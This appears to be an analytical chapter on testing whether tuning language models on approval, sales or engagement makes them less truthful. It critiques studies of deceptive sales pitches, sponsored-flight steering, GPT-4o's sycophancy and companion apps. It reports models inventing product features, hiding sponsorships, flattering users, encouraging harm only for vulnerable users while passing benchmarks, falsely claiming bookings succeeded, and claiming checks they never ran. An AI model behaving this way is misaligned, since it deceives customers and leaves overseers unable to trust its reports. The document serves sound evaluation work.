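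El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for deception before and after tuning. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, some of them from films. Each character read two messages and chose a product to buy, a candidate to support or a post to like.

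The researchers tuned each model in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for each task. The table converts the paper's percentages into approximate numbers of messages.

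| Flagged messages out of 1,024 | Model | Before tuning | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| | Llama | 23 | 25 | 27 |
| Invented figures in campaign statements | Qwen | 58 | 71 | 74 |
| | Llama | 52 | 66 | 66 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 273 | 307 | 306 |
| | Llama | 236 | 250 | 256 |
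| Invented figures in social media posts | Qwen | 17 | 41 | 49 |
| | Llama | 80 | 68 | 57 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in social media posts | Qwen | 16 | 17 | 19 |
| | Llama | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The abstract presents these results as a trade of accuracy for success, with a "6.3% increase in sales" accompanying a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is the gap between the tuned model's 56.3% win rate against its untuned version and the 50% that would be a tie. The study did not measure sales, and total sales could not change because each simulated buyer had to buy one of the two products.

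The abstract also combines gains and harms from different models and methods:

| Task | Gain in the abstract | Harm in the abstract | Harm for the model and method with that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +6.3 points (Llama, rejection fine-tuning) | Misrepresentation +14.0% | +5.7% |
| Elections | +4.9 points (Llama, text feedback) | Disinformation +22.3%, populism +12.5% | +26.2%, +8.5% |
| Social media | +7.5 points (Qwen, text feedback) | Disinformation +188.6%, harmful encouragement +16.3% | The same |

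The mismatch more than doubles the harm in sales. In elections it understates one harm and overstates the other.

Most of the percentages are also based on very few messages. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is about three extra pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, flagging 26, 26 and 18 of the untuned model's and 28, 26 and 26 of the tuned model's. Nearly all of the rise comes from the one low count for the untuned model. El and Zou call their results robust, but their standard deviations only measure variation between these repeated checks, not chance differences due to which products the models wrote about.

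In a simple two-sample test, only three of the 20 changes in the table are hard to attribute to chance. Two are increases in the number of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures, from 17 to 41 and from 17 to 49. The third is a decrease in Llama's, from 80 to 57. The 188.6% increase in the abstract is so large because Qwen started from a rate of only 1.66%, but the rise to 4.79% is still hard to explain by chance. Llama's audience liked its posts more after tuning even though fewer contained invented figures, so higher approval did not require more of them.

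Eighteen of the 20 changes are increases. This might reflect a small general effect, or a starting count that happened to be low, since both tuning methods are compared with the same one. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age and income, 13 of the 20 changes were increases. Populism and misrepresentation still rose in every case, while unsafe encouragement fell slightly on average.

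The automatic checks are another weakness. The disinformation check looks only for figures that are not in the source, so it catches a post that changed "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80 but misses false claims without numbers. The sales check looks for pitches that promote or excuse unfair or deceptive conduct, which is a vaguer test than whether each claim matches the product description. In a hand check of 20 examples, it caught eight of ten misleading pitches and wrongly flagged none of the ten honest ones. But a checker that wrongly flags 1% of honest pitches would still have a 90% chance of flagging none of those ten, and its errors alone could account for all nine flags against the untuned Qwen.

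The prompts asked the models to stay true to the product description, the biography or the news article. Qwen still invented figures more often after tuning, so such an instruction does not reliably prevent tuning from making a model less truthful. The instruction may have kept the rates lower, but every version of the experiment included it, so its effect is unknown.

El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the tuned Llama's text in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its win rate with the simulated buyers. The reported p-value of 0.0002 treats all 925 answers as independent, but they come from 38 people and cover only 49 products, so the true uncertainty is larger. The result is more reassuring than the paper's title suggests, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 tuned descriptions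 would be misleading. Deception of the kind the check detects therefore can't explain most of the preference.

The simulated buyers could not have punished a false claim, because they saw two pitches but no product data and never received the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might notice fabrications and penalise them.

### When the customer asks for a missing feature

Asking a sales assistant about a feature the product lacks is a much tougher test than having it write a pitch, because a pitch can leave out the missing feature but the assistant has to answer the question. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran this test in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

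In each of 1,200 scenarios, a customer wants a certain feature and can see only the prices of three products. The assistant can see the product data. For the cheapest product, the researchers changed the data so that the feature was present, absent or not mentioned, and put the same request each time. They compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. A language model judged what each answer claimed about the feature. The results for Llama-3-8B are:

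| Feature in the product data | Answers claiming the product has it, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases are equally common, then before tuning the data supported 73% of the assistant's claims that a product had the feature. After tuning, the data supported 39%, only slightly more than the 33% a customer would get by assuming every product had it. Over the same training, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

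This is the clearest demonstration that tuning for approval can make a selling model less accurate. The test kept the facts fixed and compared the same model before and after tuning, and the change is far too large to be chance. It also fits the checklist, because customers rated the conversation before they could discover what they had bought. Collecting feedback after the purchase would remove that flaw.

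Liang and colleagues also tested whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. They put the question to it in multiple-choice form and recorded the probability p that it gave to the claim being true. They then compared p with what it told customers, y, which is 1 if it made the claim and 0 if it denied it:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely follow its own probabilities, and an index near 1 means they are unrelated. Tuning raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model still had the information but its answers reflected it less. A low index doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model would score 0 if it always told customers the opposite of what it found probable, or if it faithfully reported mistaken beliefs.

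Besides making false claims, the tuned models more often paltered, or misled people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering harmed customers' decisions more after tuning than before, and more than unsupported claims did. An evaluator who only looks for false sentences would miss it.

The figures on paltering are less reliable than those on missing features, because people seldom agree on what counts as paltering. Agreement among the human annotators was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the shop, tuning raised paltering and three related faults by 27–58%, but across 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, they rose by only 8–10%.

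The absent-feature rate of 67.9% and El and Zou's 2.6% rate for misleading pitches measure different things. Liang and colleagues created a conflict between honesty and pleasing the customer in every absent-feature case, while a model writing a pitch could usually avoid one. How often a deployed sales assistant makes false claims therefore depends heavily on how often customers ask for features the products don't have.

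### Assistants that carry ads or earn commissions

General chat assistants now carry ads too. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google shows ads above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, its machine-written search summaries, and that Microsoft keeps the ads in Copilot separate from the answer. Google chooses the ads for AI Overviews with its existing auction, so an evaluator can test them like other ads. Evaluators need a different test when the operator wants the assistant itself to recommend whatever earns the operator money.

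In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The operator's instructions named sponsoring airlines and encouraged, but did not require, the assistant to favour them. The customer could take a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

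The models rarely lied about the flights. More often they praised the sponsored one, left out prices or failed to mention the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%. Most of this advice would have passed a check of factual claims alone, although it could cost the customer hundreds of dollars.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), a replication, found a similar pattern but also showed how fragile such numbers are. The ten newer open models it tested recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. GPT-4o did so in 45%, well below the 71% implied by the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated it. In the first attempt, the judge model ran out of space before giving a verdict, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations appear to be 4.7%. In another error, the judge model found the word "sponsoring"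 in the assistant's private reasoning and counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the customer, so the rate of hidden sponsorship appeared to be 3% instead of about 96%.

They also found that customers could largely undo the effect by first asking for a neutral comparison table, which cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for two OpenAI models. The models evidently had the information to give better advice.

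Maier and colleagues report that both OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a customer in financial distress in all 200 trials. That count may be too high, because the test included any answer that contained certain lenders' names or phrases such as "payday loan", even if the answer advised against them. Maier and colleagues inspected 30 answers and estimated that fewer than 2% were such errors, but 30 answers are too few to establish that. Even if none of the 30 was an error, the true rate could be as high as 10%.

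Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. People who used a search engine with sponsored placements chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected if sponsorship had no effect. People who used a chat assistant that promoted those books chose one 61.2% of the time. Labelling the books "Sponsored" did not significantly reduce that share, and when the assistant was instructed to hide its aim, fewer than 10% of people detected it. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, they were no worse than the rest on average, so the experiment measures how strongly an assistant can steer people but not how much they lose as a result.

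These experiments show that many models will act on a conflict of interest when the operator's instructions create one. An assistant trained on sales could learn the same behaviour with no instruction for an auditor to find, but none of these studies tuned a model on commissions to test that.

Ordinary quality tests are unlikely to reveal the problem. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that asking a chatbot to include ads lowered its scores on some standard benchmarks by only about 2%. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for ads placed inside chat answers, people compare two versions on six points, including how smoothly the ad fits, how likely they are to click and which version seems more trustworthy. None of the six covers whether the ad's claims are true, so tuning an assistant on these ratings would reward ads that seem trustworthy even if their claims are false.

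### A before-and-after test of claims

Evaluators can combine the best parts of these studies into a test for any model that writes ads or sells, if they have access to the versions before and after tuning.

1. **Fix the facts.** For each product, list what is true, what is false and what nobody knows. Include drawbacks that a buyer would want to hear about. For a sales assistant, write questions about features in all three groups.
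2. **Generate matching outputs.** Give both versions the same products, prompts and settings, and save every output. If possible, tune a third copy on outputs chosen at random. This shows whether any change comes from the approval signal or from retraining as such. El and Zou's Qwen needed this control, because rejection fine-tuning left its win rate in sales at 50.1% while its flagged pitches rose from 9 to 15.
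3. **Check each claim.** Have people who don't know which version wrote a text mark every claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and note any serious omission. If a language model does the marking, compare it with human judgements on several hundred honest texts, because even a few false alarms can swamp a rare fault.
4. **Follow the money.** If the assistant earns commissions, repeat each question with a different product as the paying one. Any change in the recommendation is due to the payment.
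5. **Check what reaches the public.** Where advertisers choose among suggestions, as with AdLlama, test the ones they choose as well as everything the model writes.

The marking might look like this for an invented cordless vacuum cleaner:

| Fact sheet | Text before tuning | Text after tuning | Mark for the tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs 2.1 kg | "Weighs just 2.1 kg" | "Weighs just 2.1 kg" | Supported |
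| Runs 25 minutes on low, 8 on high | "Up to 25 minutes, or 8 on high" | "Cleans for up to 25 minutes" | True, with a serious omission |
| No HEPA filter | Nothing | "HEPA filter traps allergens" | Contradicted |
| Noise level unknown | Nothing | "Whisper-quiet" | Unsupported |

A checker that looked only for contradictions would find one fault in the tuned text, even though three of the text's four claims could mislead a buyer.

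An evaluator can compare the versions by counting the products for which only the tuned text contains a false claim and those for which only the original does. If tuning made no difference, the two counts should be about equal, and their difference should usually be no more than twice the square root of their sum. If 40 products gained a false claim and 15 lost one, the difference is 25 and the limit is about 15, so tuning very probably made the model less accurate. If the counts are 6 and 3, twice as many products gained a false claim as lost one, but the difference is 3 and the limit is 6, so the evaluator needs to test more products before drawing a conclusion.

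## Testing chat assistants tuned on user ratings

People ask general chat assistants about anything, so an evaluator can't check the answers against a single fact sheet. User ratings appeal to developers because they are free and cover every subject. OpenAI's is the best-documented case of such ratings going wrong because the company published its own account.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

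OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates its models. OpenAI trains a model to imitate good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Staff test many small changes separately and combine them into one candidate.

The April candidate combined changes to feedback, memory and data freshness, including a new reward computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably contributed to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

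| Check before launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on trials by expert staff | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI launched the new version because of users' reaction to it. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

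OpenAI had used users' approval twice, first as a training reward and then as grounds for the launch. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should do well in a test that counts thumbs-up, whether it has become more useful or only more flattering, so the good A/B result was weak evidence of quality. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but OpenAI launched the model despite it.

Return visits didn't reveal the flattery either. For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that people in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the winning version, known internally as HH. Tuning a feed for retention can undo some of the damage from clickbait, but in this test the return rate favoured the flattering model.

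The version that OpenAI restored, GG, was sycophantic too, so a test that compared HH only with GG would have understated the problem. Chief executive Sam Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. Going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that removed only that reward. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Such a message can cause a model to flatter people without any change to its training.

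OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, and said it would give hands-on trials more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

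GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusions. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that listed goals including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

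Meta ran a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the Meta AI assistant would get a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this reward, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

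| Weight of predicted hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, the method produced up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. However, the version with 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as measured by a reward model fitted to expert judgements. The two scores generally rose together, so some of that loss may have occurred because training focused more on hearts and less on helpfulness. The experiment included no separate measure of factual accuracy.

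Tuning a model on a rating can reinforce behavior that earns the rating without helping the user, such as unnecessary goodbyes. Users often add a heart when a conversation ends, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The most heavily tuned version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users whose messages were unclear. Its tone also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

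### When a few users reward harmful answers

An earlier simulation had produced much worse behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the assistant talked to these users, and the researchers trained it towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. They set up four situations in which a bad answer could earn a good rating.

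| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good experience after doing it | To leave out the risks |
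| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice cases. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable. These users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The assistant learned to recognise the vulnerable users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. Even if it did so every time, the average rate across all users would be only 2%. This model scored about the same as the original on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks.

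Neither attempted fix worked reliably. The first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little, while benchmark scores improved, which made the model look safer than it was. The second used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the judge was clearly best. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect.

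The experiment shows what can happen if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the rewards into the simulation and admit that the advice setting was unrealistic. Meta's experiment has since confirmed that models exploit real users' reactions, though the reported models did so by saying goodbye and being cheerful, not by encouraging drug use. In ChatGPT, serious harm seems to fall on a small minority. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it; nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show that the model had learned to single them out.

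### How much sycophancy comes from ratings

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on preference training, of which RLHF is the best-known form. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this by measuring sycophancy in three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after every stage of training. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Behaviour | After pre-training | After imitating example answers | After preference training | Final model |
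|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or validates in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The big rise in flattering advice came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. Finding that an assistant flatters people therefore doesn't show that user ratings caused it.

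This corrects the usual account of where sycophancy begins, but it doesn't rule out user ratings as a cause. The study examined three published training recipes and did not test the effect of adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product. GPT-4o became noticeably more sycophantic in a single late update.

Human preferences lean only slightly towards agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons and separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and the rest were ties.

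| User's claim | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Chatbot Arena voters | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since people should prefer an answer that confirms a true claim. The 23.4-point gap among Arena voters whose moral claims were invalid is worrying. Annotators in the Community Alignment project slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases, so the problem depends on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to do.

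### Leaderboards that run on votes

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. A developer can use these scores to choose which version of a model to release, as it would use the results of an A/B test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard site as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

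Testing many versions and publishing the best raises the score partly through luck. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, found that testing ten versions added about 100 points, though another passage in their paper gives 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the simulated spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of comparisons, and an 11-point lead means winning just under 52%.

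LMArena is probably right that luck adds little in the long run, since new votes remove it. But if one of the 27 versions really pleases voters more, it keeps that advantage, and LMArena counts this as an improvement in the model. Whether the model is also more accurate depends on how well votes track accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also trained a model on data from Arena. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a set of Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The model had clearly improved at the Arena test without gaining general knowledge, though a language model judged the answers, so the result doesn't directly measure human votes. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several private versions. Arena marks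 their scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

**Votes and correctness.** In July 2026 Arena published a comparison of its users' votes with the factual accuracy of the answers, using automated search agents to check more than two million claims from real conversations. In ordinary text chats the average answer contained five checkable claims, of which 87% were true, or about two false claims in every three answers. Models with higher vote scores were only slightly more factual, and Arena called the two measures "largely orthogonal", or nearly unrelated.

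Arena's post doesn't give the correlation between popularity and factuality. If it is 0.1, the selection arithmetic described earlier implies that a developer who picks the most popular of 27 versions gains 0.2 standard deviations in factuality, compared with 2.0 for one who picks the most factual. Arena now offers a ranking that gives factuality a weight of 25%, but visitors have to switch it on. Ranking on factuality alone would favor models that refuse to answer, because they make no false claims.

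Voters often reward signs of accuracy that they haven't checked. *Search Arena* (2025) found that irrelevant citations helped answers almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. *SciArena* (2025), which studied a similar site for questions about scientific literature, found that supporting citations helped and irrelevant ones hurt. Voters there may know the literature well enough to check more of the claims.

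Surge AI, which has a rival leaderboard, disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. It published only a few examples. Some disagreements may be matters of taste, but in one case the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area.

### What the ratings do measure

Developers can fairly object that ratings contain information they can't easily get elsewhere. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, new users who gave a larger share of thumbs-down on their first day were less likely to be active in the second week, and those who gave more hearts were more likely to be active. Users also gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct.

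An early check of votes was also fairly reassuring. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), graduate students fact-checked the answers in a sample of comparisons. Ordinary voters agreed with the students 5 to 10 percentage points less often than the students agreed with one another, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. But the sample compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models, and voters can probably recognise a large difference in quality more easily than a small difference in accuracy between two leading models.

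User ratings are good at revealing failures that users can see, such as a misunderstood question or a broken reply, but are poor evidence of whether claims users can't check are accurate. They can also penalise an assistant for admitting that it doesn't know. Participants in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024) chose a false answer over a true but uninformative one in 273 of 400 comparisons.

### Companion apps tuned to keep people talking

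Some companion apps, which offer artificial friends or characters to talk to, train their chat models directly on how long people stay. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how the company behind the Chai app trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, then compared them for 30 days with a version that had no reward model. Reward models that predicted whether users would ask for a different reply, a more direct sign of dissatisfaction, lengthened conversations much less than those that predicted whether users would continue. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) also judges chat models by retention and average time per visiting user, and treats more time as a sign of quality.

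Training on users' heart reactions taught a Meta model to say goodbye too soon. A reward for longer conversations should have the opposite effect. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers said goodbye to companion apps 1,200 times and classified the replies. Some ignored the farewell, pressed the user with questions or implied that leaving would hurt the character. The apps' operators benefit if such replies keep users talking, but the experiment didn't compare versions of an app, so it can't show whether tuning produced them.

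Among users of Zo, an older chatbot, those with the longest sessions had fewer sessions in total, according to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024). This is only a correlation, but tuning a companion for longer conversations may not increase return visits, or vice versa. Neither measure shows whether what the companion said was true.

### Sycophancy in recent models and its effects

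ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark, tests how far models protect a user's self-image when giving personal advice. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the 11 models tested protected it 45 percentage points more often than people did. Some of the cases came from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers to judge them, so the human replies may have been unusually blunt. In a separate test that didn't rely on human replies, researchers described a moral conflict from each side in turn, and the models supported whichever side was asking in 48% of cases.

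Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. Adding a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of such agreement by 7 percentage points. An assistant may therefore pass a test on a blank account but do worse with a user whose profile it has.

Training a chat assistant to sound friendlier can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when the user had stated a belief. This is a reason to test accuracy after tuning on heart or thumb ratings, even if only the tone seems to have changed.

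Arena's Alignment Index, published in October 2026, compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions in which they worked as agents. Newer generations behaved better, but even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks that they never performed. A user who can't see the work may well approve such a claim, as the simulated customers did when the assistant lied about a booking.

Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made people less willing to act considerately, misled novices solving problems, and increased extremism and overconfidence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes users who noticed the sycophancy and say they stopped conversing with the assistant and now use it only for practical tasks. Their withdrawal could eventually appear in retention figures, but users who enjoy the flattery may offset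 it.

### Testing the same question with different users

An evaluator can test a chat assistant by asking each factual question three times, once neutrally, once suggesting the right answer and once suggesting a wrong one. Without the right suggestions, an assistant that contradicted every user would look free of sycophancy. Suppose 60% of real users ask neutrally, 30% suggest the right answer and 10% suggest a wrong one. The percentages of correct answers below are invented.

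| How the user asks | Correct before tuning | Correct after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrally | 80% | 82% |
| Suggesting the right answer | 88% | 95% |
| Suggesting a wrong answer | 70% | 60% |
| All users | 81.4% | 83.7% |

Overall accuracy rose, but the assistant became less accurate when users suggested wrong answers, which is when they most needed correcting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that accuracy from 70% to 60%, the evaluator needs to test each version on about 350 questions that include a wrong suggestion.

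The evaluator should repeat the questions with different user profiles, including people who seem lonely, dependent or easily persuaded, and report each group's results separately. The "before" version should predate the use of ratings, since the previous release may already have the fault, as GG did. For a model trained on live feedback, standard benchmarks may contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting suspicious conversations of the kind it was trained on, which usually only the developer can do.

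## Changing what the system is tuned for

If a test shows that tuning has reduced accuracy, the operator can keep the optimiser and give it a different target. Some signals are harder to fake than others, which partly answers the common objection that people will game any new signal as they gamed the old one. A catchy headline is enough to win a click, but a buyer will still be pleased with a purchase a month later only if the product is good or they can't tell that it's bad.

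### From clicks to watch time to surveys

The smallest change is to reward behaviour that takes more of the user's time or effort. YouTube did this in 2012, when it added watch time to its recommendation system. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives the example of a viewer who wants highlights of a Wimbledon match, clicks on a video that promises them, and finds a fan in a bedroom talking about the match. The old system counted that click as a success. After the change, a video that people left after a few seconds ranked below one they watched for 20 minutes.

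Views fell by 20% immediately after the change, but Cunningham and colleagues report that retention later rose. A short launch test judged on clicks would therefore have rejected the change. Participants in their workshop had seen the same pattern elsewhere. Slow or deliberate actions, such as saving a post, following its author or writing a long comment, were generally worth more for retention than quick ones.

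Creators can game watch time by padding their videos. Suppose a cook stretches a three-minute recipe video to twelve minutes. If half the viewers leave after four minutes and half stay to the end, the long version averages eight minutes per view, while the short one can't average more than three. Even without padding, watch time can be a poor measure of what viewers value, because people stay up late watching random videos and regret it. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five. Few viewers answer, so YouTube uses a model to predict everyone else's ratings and checks the predictions against answers it kept out of the training data.

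Arab News raised the concern that YouTube's use of predicted satisfaction could trap people in bubbles of misinformation. YouTube has since partly conceded this, writing that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat. A better satisfaction survey would not have helped, so YouTube added a separate accuracy signal, discussed below.

YouTube now gives its system two goals, to find videos each viewer wants to watch and to maximise long-term satisfaction. An undated YouTube guide still lists click-through rate and average viewing time alongside likes and surveys. The Mozilla Foundation argues that the company continues to put engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. These accounts are compatible, since one score can combine all of these signals. The ranking depends on how much each one counts, and YouTube says its system follows no set formula. Outsiders can therefore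 establish that surveys affect the ranking, but not by how much.

Copying defeats all of these signals, because people can copy videos that viewers are already known to like. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the US, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages and groups for American identity groups. They mainly reposted content that had already drawn high engagement. YouTube has responded to copying with a rule meant to focus its short-video recommendations on original work, according to Romero (2026) in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content*. The rule targets copying, but an original video can still be false.

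### Predicting how people would answer

Ranking by survey takes three steps. The operator shows a question after a small random sample of views, trains a model to predict the answers, and then uses the model to score every item, including those nobody has been asked about. Take two posts, with invented figures:

| Per 1,000 views | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| People who click | 50 | 80 |
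| Share of clickers who are glad they did | 80% | 30% |
| Glad readers | 40 | 24 |

Ranking by clicks puts the second post above the first. Multiplying the chance of a click by the chance that the person is glad they clicked reverses the order.

Operators usually add the survey prediction to the existing score instead of replacing it. If the score is clicks plus w times glad readers, the first post ranks higher only when w is above 1.875. With a smaller w, the operator could truthfully say that it uses surveys while leaving these posts in the same order. The method also fails if the second post is a pleasant falsehood that readers believe. If 90% of its clickers are glad, it has 72 glad readers and ranks higher under either score.

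Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company uses a survey to help rank short videos on Facebook. Viewers answer the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds, reduces them to yes or no, and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranking model's predictions. Meta then modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and moves down those with a low one.

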